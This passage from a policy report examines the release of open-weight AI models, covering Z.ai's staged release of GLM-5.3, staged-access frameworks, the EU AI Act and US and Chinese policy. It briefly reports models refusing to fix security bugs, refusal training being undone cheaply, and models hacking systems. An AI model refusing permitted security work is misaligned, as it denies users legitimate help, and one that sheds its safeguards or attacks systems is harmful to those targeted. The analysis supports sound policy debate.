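- Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what, and a toolkit for building agents.
- Okta contributed software for establishing an agent's identity.

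Some of these tools, including PyRIT and Cedar, were already public before the alliance existed.

The Open Secure AI Alliance's most original proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which organisations would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI agents. The alliance would analyse the reports, warn anyone affected and identify the safeguards that keep failing. This could help a great deal, because companies rarely want to publicise their own break-ins. However, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the plan as a draft for discussion, and the plan was still a request for comments in September, according to the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*.

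The alliance has also moved from NVIDIA to the Linux Foundation, which announced the change on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026). Vaughan-Nichols (2026) had found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the group, and expects the move to make other companies more willing to contribute.

These contributions are useful, but most of them don't depend on open weights. A company can use an open-source identity system or testing tool with Claude or GPT. The alliance argues that security depends on all the software around an agent, so the model's openness is only one of many considerations. The Hugging Face incident is therefore better evidence for publishing weights than anything the alliance has built.

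### Power and the cost of large models

If a few companies own all the capable models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, said he trusted the community more than a "centralized, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology. The Mozilla letter adds that hasty regulation could concentrate power further. A few dominant providers would also be the single points of failure that Microsoft's open letter warned about.

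Seger and colleagues reply that "democratising AI" can mean four things. Publishing weights does most to widen participation in development, because more people can adapt the model. It also helps more people use AI and share the profits, though with limits. It does least to give the public a say in how companies and governments control the technology, since a company usually decides alone whether to publish.

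Cost is the main limit. In 2023 Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million and cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion within years. Running a finished model is far cheaper. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2 takes up 744 gigabytes, so it needs at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes each. At the rental price Seger and colleagues used, about $2 an hour per chip, ten chips cost roughly $15,000 a month before other expenses. A medium-sized company could afford this, but most individuals could not. The $1 billion at the low end of the training projection would rent more than 5,000 such sets of chips for a year.

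Open weights let many organisations run and adapt an advanced model, but only a few can make the next one. Those few still choose the training data and can stop publishing weights at any time. If they do, the organisations that depend on them can keep using the models they have, but those models soon fall behind newer ones.

The cost of matching an older model falls quickly, which helps the case for openness. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 by September 2022. As costs fall, more developers can match older models, even if they can't build the leading ones. Keeping one model closed therefore only delays the spread of its abilities to honest users and criminals alike.

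Spreading power also gives more of it to governments that want to control their own people. Seger and colleagues list surveillance among the likely misuses of open models, and the protest-monitoring software that OpenAI found in 2025 appeared to run on Llama. A closed developer may also help such a government, but it can refuse.

### Who profits from each position

Nvidia sells the chips that organisations need to run their own models, so it gains if thousands of them run their own. *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* (Patience, Montenegro and Ashley, 2026) links the alliance's launch to Nvidia's ambitions for its own platform. The alliance says that widely shared models extend competition to "chips, applications, and services". Nvidia would benefit from more customers, though not from more competition in chips. Cloud companies can earn money by hosting models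 they did not pay to train, and security companies can build products on them.

Publishing weights also benefits developers and can strengthen a large company's position. Seger and colleagues point out that a developer can easily bring outsiders' improvements into its own products, and that the people who make them are already trained in its tools if it wants to hire them.

Closed developers have the opposite interest, because free models compete with the model access they sell. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, accused the leading closed companies in July 2026 of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He also said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, though that claim rests on one developer's account. Mozilla had argued in 2024 that closed companies'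 warnings about misuse concealed an attempt to stifle competition.

A warning can be true even when the company giving it has a commercial motive, and independent tests have confirmed much of what Anthropic found about GLM-5.3's hacking abilities. Admissions that go against a company's interest deserve particular attention. Z.ai builds its reputation by publishing weights, yet it joined Concordia AI in describing the risks of doing so as irreversible. Nvidia campaigns for open models but acknowledges that people can weaken the safeguards and use the models for attacks.

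## Staged release and legal restriction

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, give selected users access first, or decide not to publish them at all. Governments can restrict who publishes, hosts, buys or uses a model. Most of these measures bind companies and public bodies that already obey the law, so they are more effective against crime if they take effect before the weights are public.

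| Measure | What it could prevent | Whom it binds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Attacks on flaws that defenders fix during the delay | The developer that chooses it | Honest users wait |
| EU duties for the riskiest models | Releases without serious testing | Developers that offer models in the EU | Testing and paperwork |
| Ban on government purchases | Faulty or manipulated models in public systems | Agencies and their contractors | Fewer and dearer models to choose from |
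| Ban on models already published | Open commercial use | Companies, hosts and honest individuals | Replacing models, losing research |
| Limits on future releases | The spread of new abilities | Developers in the countries that adopt them | Users move to other countries' models |

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Staged release is older than the current dispute. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model over fears of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). OpenAI published increasingly large versions over nine months and then the full model.

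On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights while it tested the model and strengthened the safeguards, which took two weeks. Z.ai wrote in the model card that this ability "developed faster than we expected", but the company can only have been partly surprised, since it had trained the model to look for vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that Z.ai wanted a model that discovers flaws and also got one that is much better at exploiting them.

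A small group of security partners tried the model first, in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through its own service and planned to reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users. According to noze, the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 25 August, eleven days after the announcement. 凤凰网 reports that Z.ai formally announced the release of the weights on 28 August, after what the company described to the Chinese press as two extra weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation.

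Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders, arguing that volunteer programmers and small security teams should have advanced tools without depending on a few closed companies. It also started Open Source Shield, a programme that audits selected projects and gives their maintainers access to its models. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner is not a neutral observer, because Concordia AI wrote its release framework with Z.ai, but the delay sets a precedent that other Chinese developers will have to follow or justify breaking.

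### What two weeks could achieve

A delay can reduce harm if testers find something that changes the developer's decision, or if defenders repair their systems before attackers get the model. There is little public evidence that either happened on a large scale with GLM-5.3. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights appeared, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. By contrast, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI published the weights.

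The time for repairs was also short. Even if patches were ready on the first day and half of the machines still unpatched installed them every two weeks, half would still be exposed after a two-week delay, compared with under 2% after twelve weeks. Finding the flaws and writing the patches would take additional time.

The main criticism is that the delay left no lasting protection. Z.ai described three layers of defence: software that screens requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training came with the published weights, and Anthropic's researchers undid most of it cheaply. Verifying users also became pointless once anyone could run the same functions independently. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the published model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary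 guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploiting flaws.

The critics are right about the protection, but it would be unfair to call the delay worthless. Project Glasswing showed how many flaws trusted defenders can find with early access to a strong model. Z.ai took the same approach but gave its partners days of early access, while Anthropic's partners had months.

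### The security review in the licence

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the plain MIT licence, but added a condition to the licence for its main model, GLM-5.3. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the condition in full. It applies to companies that sell access to models or to fine-tuning and that, together with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion over any twelve months. Such a company must pass Z.ai's security review before it uses GLM-5.3 for any commercial purpose, and Z.ai decides what the review covers.

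Everyone else has almost the same freedom as under the MIT licence. The clause also exempts companies that build the model into a finished product or merely pass requests on to another host. It therefore binds a handful of very large cloud companies, which are the hosts most likely to monitor their customers already. A criminal can use a smaller host or a private copy. GLM-5.3-Flash, which can also build working attacks, has no such condition.

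The review may still do some good if it leads a large host to install filters it would otherwise have left out. But it also makes companies' lawyers cautious because, as Brand and Lambert point out, the English text does not define "affiliates".

### OpenAI's warning

OpenAI responded three days after Z.ai's announcement with *The Defender's Window*, in which its president, Brockman, wrote that an open-weight model due at the end of August "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name GLM-5.3 but linked to its launch page. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had begun to release its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders.

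Brockman urged organisations to use the remaining time to put AI agents to work on their own systems, starting with those exposed to the internet, and to have the agents help write and test the repairs. He did not ask for a ban. As an example, he had ChatGPT examine his personal website, where it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. Many of those problems were probably harmless on their own, and a hospital with thousands of old machines can't make repairs that fast.

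The advice favours OpenAI's products, though Brockman says competitors' tools would also work. His admission that OpenAI had underestimated its own models is more revealing, because it came after the models had broken into Hugging Face. Z.ai could have misjudged GLM-5.3 in the same way, and only longer testing before publication could have revealed that in time.

### Thinking Machines' stages

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines Lab, the American company behind the open-weight Inkling models, proposes to widen access step by step, choosing at each point the most open option that the evidence supports.

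| Form of access | Who gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Selected defenders | Finding and fixing weaknesses early |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Building filters and detection tools |
| Direct study of the weights | Vetted safety researchers | Learning how the model fails and what it can do at worst |
| Monitored public service | Everyone | Seeing how people try to misuse it |
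| Published weights | Everyone | Free use, study and change |

Hosted fine-tuning gives the customer much of the benefit of an open-weight model, while the developer keeps the weights and can withdraw access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it benefits if developers adopt this stage.

Under Thinking Machines' plan, a model may stop at any stage before publication, and one that seems too dangerous today may become acceptable after defences improve. The company admits that it has not settled what evidence should allow a move to the next stage, what should stop one, or how to measure whether society is ready. These are the hardest parts of the plan, and until they are settled, a developer under commercial pressure can decide that almost any evidence is enough.

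Giving researchers direct access to a model also risks a leak, as happened with the first LLaMA. A developer can reduce that risk by having researchers work on its own machines, though this makes them somewhat less independent.

Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines had its own staff and four outside organisations test the model, and it also tested versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, because people could already download models at least as capable in the dangerous fields. The staged release process will be properly tested only when the company has a model more capable than those already available.

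### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues turn the same idea into a decision rule. The developer weighs a model's abilities, likely users and surroundings against society's defences, then puts the model in one of three zones.

- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that somebody has altered to remove the safeguards. The developer may publish the weights, with documentation and a way to collect reports of problems.
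- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the hosting platforms. The developer limits access to vetted users, releases in stages, or offers a hosted service while it decides about the weights.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a line set in advance, for example in biology or hacking. The developer suspends the release until it has reassessed the model.

A closed model can stay yellow indefinitely, because identity checks and monitoring keep working. An open-weight developer loses those measures once it publishes the weights. Waiting doesn't change the weights, so a yellow model can move to green only if tests show it is less dangerous than the developer feared, the developer alters it, or defences outside the company have improved.

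Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Their test required Z.ai to have good reason to think that an altered copy of the model posed a broadly acceptable risk. Anthropic's later findings make that doubtful, although Z.ai could reply that the model also helps defenders. Z.ai helped write the framework, classified its own model and made the final decision. The zones would be much more credible if an outside body had the power to delay a release.

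If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework offers only warnings, patches and removal from hosting sites, which leave others to deal with the problem. The zones are also voluntary. A developer may never have heard of them, or may ignore them because it needs publicity before its next funding round.

### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models that qualify as free and open-source don't have to keep the technical documentation or inform other companies, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

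To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, the licence must let people access, use, change and share the model, and the developer must publish the weights with information on the model's architecture and use. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence fails if it allows only research, forbids commercial use, or makes companies above a certain size ask for permission. A licence may still require users to credit the developer, and it may forbid uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights if that restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate.

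This test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's because it allows some safety restrictions and does not require the training code. MIT and Apache 2.0 pass easily. Llama's limit of 700 million users and Kimi K3's revenue limit would probably fail. GLM-5.3's clause is harder to classify because it concerns security, but it would probably also fail because it depends on a company's revenue and lets Z.ai decide what the review covers. Z.ai would then have to file more paperwork with regulators because of a clause it added in the name of safety.

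The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, whose faults could cause harm across the whole EU. Open models are otherwise excused because openness already gives outsiders much of the information that the paperwork would contain, but it does not make a dangerous model less dangerous. According to the Act's preamble, protective measures are also harder to apply after an open release. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

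The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number is

calculations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

where active weights are those that the model uses for each token. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights but uses only 40 billion at a time. A model of that design would cross the line after about 42 trillion tokens, or somewhat fewer once later training is included. An efficient model could thus be good at hacking and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can classify such a model as a systemic risk anyway, but somebody has to notice it first.

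The duties apply to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Collecting a fine from a company with no European office would be difficult. A developer can also exclude Europeans in its licence, as Meta did for part of Llama 4. This keeps European companies from using the model, but criminals there can ignore the licence.

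These duties rarely apply to people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally count as new providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A hospital therefore doesn't have to file reports about its fine-tuned model. The duties also don't apply to someone who removes a model's refusals for $200 and publishes the result, although other laws may still apply to what people do with it.

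### American policy from 2024 to 2026

American policy was at first cautious about restricting open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, reported on them at President Biden's request. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out later. It advised the government to gather evidence on marginal risk, compare it with warning signs agreed in advance, and keep the ability to act. This was sensible advice for the models of 2024, but it depended on the government watching closely and deciding quickly.

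The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favourable to openness. It described open models as valuable for business, research and America's influence abroad, and let developers decide whether to publish their models. It also called for testing Chinese models for political bias. When the strongest open-weight models turned out to be Chinese, encouraging openness began to conflict with containing China.

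The government's toughest actions in 2026 nevertheless applied to closed American models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, even one living in the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Two weeks later the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, and later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. The White House also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly over similar fears about hacking (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*).

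These orders worked because one company controlled all access to each model. GLM-5.2 was released for free, but most tests put it well behind Mythos at building attacks, so SecureWorld's argument that the release undercut the whole strategy was premature. The argument became much stronger two months later with GLM-5.3, which American officials could not shut off.

### Export controls, purchasing bans and warnings

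American export rules control technology that leaves the country or reaches foreigners, but they generally do not cover technology that is already public. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. A new rule could require American developers to get a licence before publishing weights, though it might face a First Amendment challenge. An American appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects computer source code as speech, but it is an open question whether that protection extends to model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person wrote.

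Export controls do little against models that come from abroad. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it but does not stop Americans from downloading its model GLM-5.3. Khawam concludes that the controls can still help at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is the supply of advanced chips, because developers without them train fewer and weaker models.

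Chip controls may also encourage the releases that worry US officials. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve customers and train their next model at the same time. If they publish a model's weights, other people supply the chips to run it.

Purchasing bans have a narrower purpose. Several American states barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025, mainly because of where it sends data. The House report of November 2026 recommends a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, which would also cover weights that an agency runs itself. Such a ban could protect agencies from hidden behaviour and insecure code, and it is fairly easy to enforce against contractors who want to keep their contracts. It would not make cyberattacks from outside harder. Contractors would have to find out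 which of their products contain a Chinese derivative, which proved hard for Cursor's customers.

The report arranges its recommendations in five groups: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences (the longest group), punishing illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China compare the language models to DJI's cheap Chinese drones, which police forces and farmers had adopted widely before the government moved to restrict new foreign-made drones in December 2025. The comparison supports acting early, since a late restriction on new drones leaves existing ones in use.

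Companies would choose an American alternative only if it were cheap and good enough. It would reduce dependence on Beijing, but an American open-weight model with the same hacking ability would be just as useful to a criminal. Reducing the use of Chinese models and reducing misuse require different policies, but people debating the issue in Washington often conflate the two goals.

Official warnings are the least burdensome measure, but nobody has to follow them. The advisory that the NSA, FBI and CISA issued in September may lead a cautious bank to drop a Chinese model, and defenders can use CAISI's published tests to learn what to prepare for. Neither gives fraudsters a reason to change tools. Axios reported in August that the administration appeared to be looking at ways to regulate open models as well, which would be a sharp change from the Action Plan.

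### Why Beijing has allowed the releases

China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or by private instruction. Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The government has since allowed the release of GLM-5.3 as well.

Webster thinks the Chinese government wants both AI development and security, and has not decided what to do when they conflict. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster does not. The second of Xi's four points was about security and control, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against losing control of AI. Chinese rules on generative AI also give equal emphasis to development and security.

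China has benefited from open models, which have put its technology into products around the world, attracted investors and talent to its start-ups, and pressed American companies to lower their prices. The political risk at home seems small, because a dissident could run a model in private but would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt a change of policy. A strong open-weight model can help someone attack a Chinese power company as easily as an American one.

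Official guidance so far promotes responsible openness. TC260, the national standards committee behind China's AI safety governance framework, recommends that developers and open-source communities work together on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying security duties, according to Tse and colleagues. This falls well short of requiring a licence to publish a model. It also relies partly on lists of prohibited uses, which quickly disappear as people adapt and republish a model.

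Governments could also restrict access for commercial reasons. The House report says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. That would slow the spread of dangerous abilities but leave the many foreign companies that build on Chinese weights with increasingly outdated models.

### Existing copies and future releases

Opponents of restriction often say that a ban is unenforceable because people already have copies, which is mostly true for published models. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 has shown about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. Downloads overstate the number of copies, but if only one in a hundred left a lasting file, the police would have to find about 4,100 files on unknown machines in many countries, and anyone with a copy they missed could share it again.

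Even so, a ban would change what companies do. Hugging Face, as an American company, would remove the model's pages, cloud services would stop offering the model, and most businesses would switch to another. The largest models need hardware that few individuals own, so requiring cloud companies to check who rents it could hinder some attackers, though less so for the compressed versions, which need less hardware. A ban on existing copies would take the model away from nearly all its honest users and only inconvenience some of the criminals, which is not worthwhile unless the model itself endangers the people who run it.

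Limits on future releases do not have this problem. At most a few dozen organisations can train a leading model, and they have offices, bank accounts and large orders for chips. A government can require them to pass an independent test before they publish a model, and can punish any that don't. The copies of GLM-5.3 already in circulation are not a reason to exempt its successor from such a rule. Those copies would still be useful to attackers, but less so each year as people patch the flaws GLM-5.3 can find.

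A legal restriction on releasing model weights would only delay access until developers outside its reach can build the same thing, and a thief or an insider could leak weights that a company meant to keep. A stricter test would also deny honest users more models. A threshold tied to one severe danger, such as helping novices make a biological weapon, would hold back few models, while one based on a general suspicion of hacking ability could restrict nearly every good programming model.

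Jurisdiction is the larger difficulty. The US government can stop Nvidia or Thinking Machines from publishing models, but not Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, which only the Chinese government can stop. Since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, a US limit alone would remove few of the strongest ones and lead more American companies to use Chinese models.
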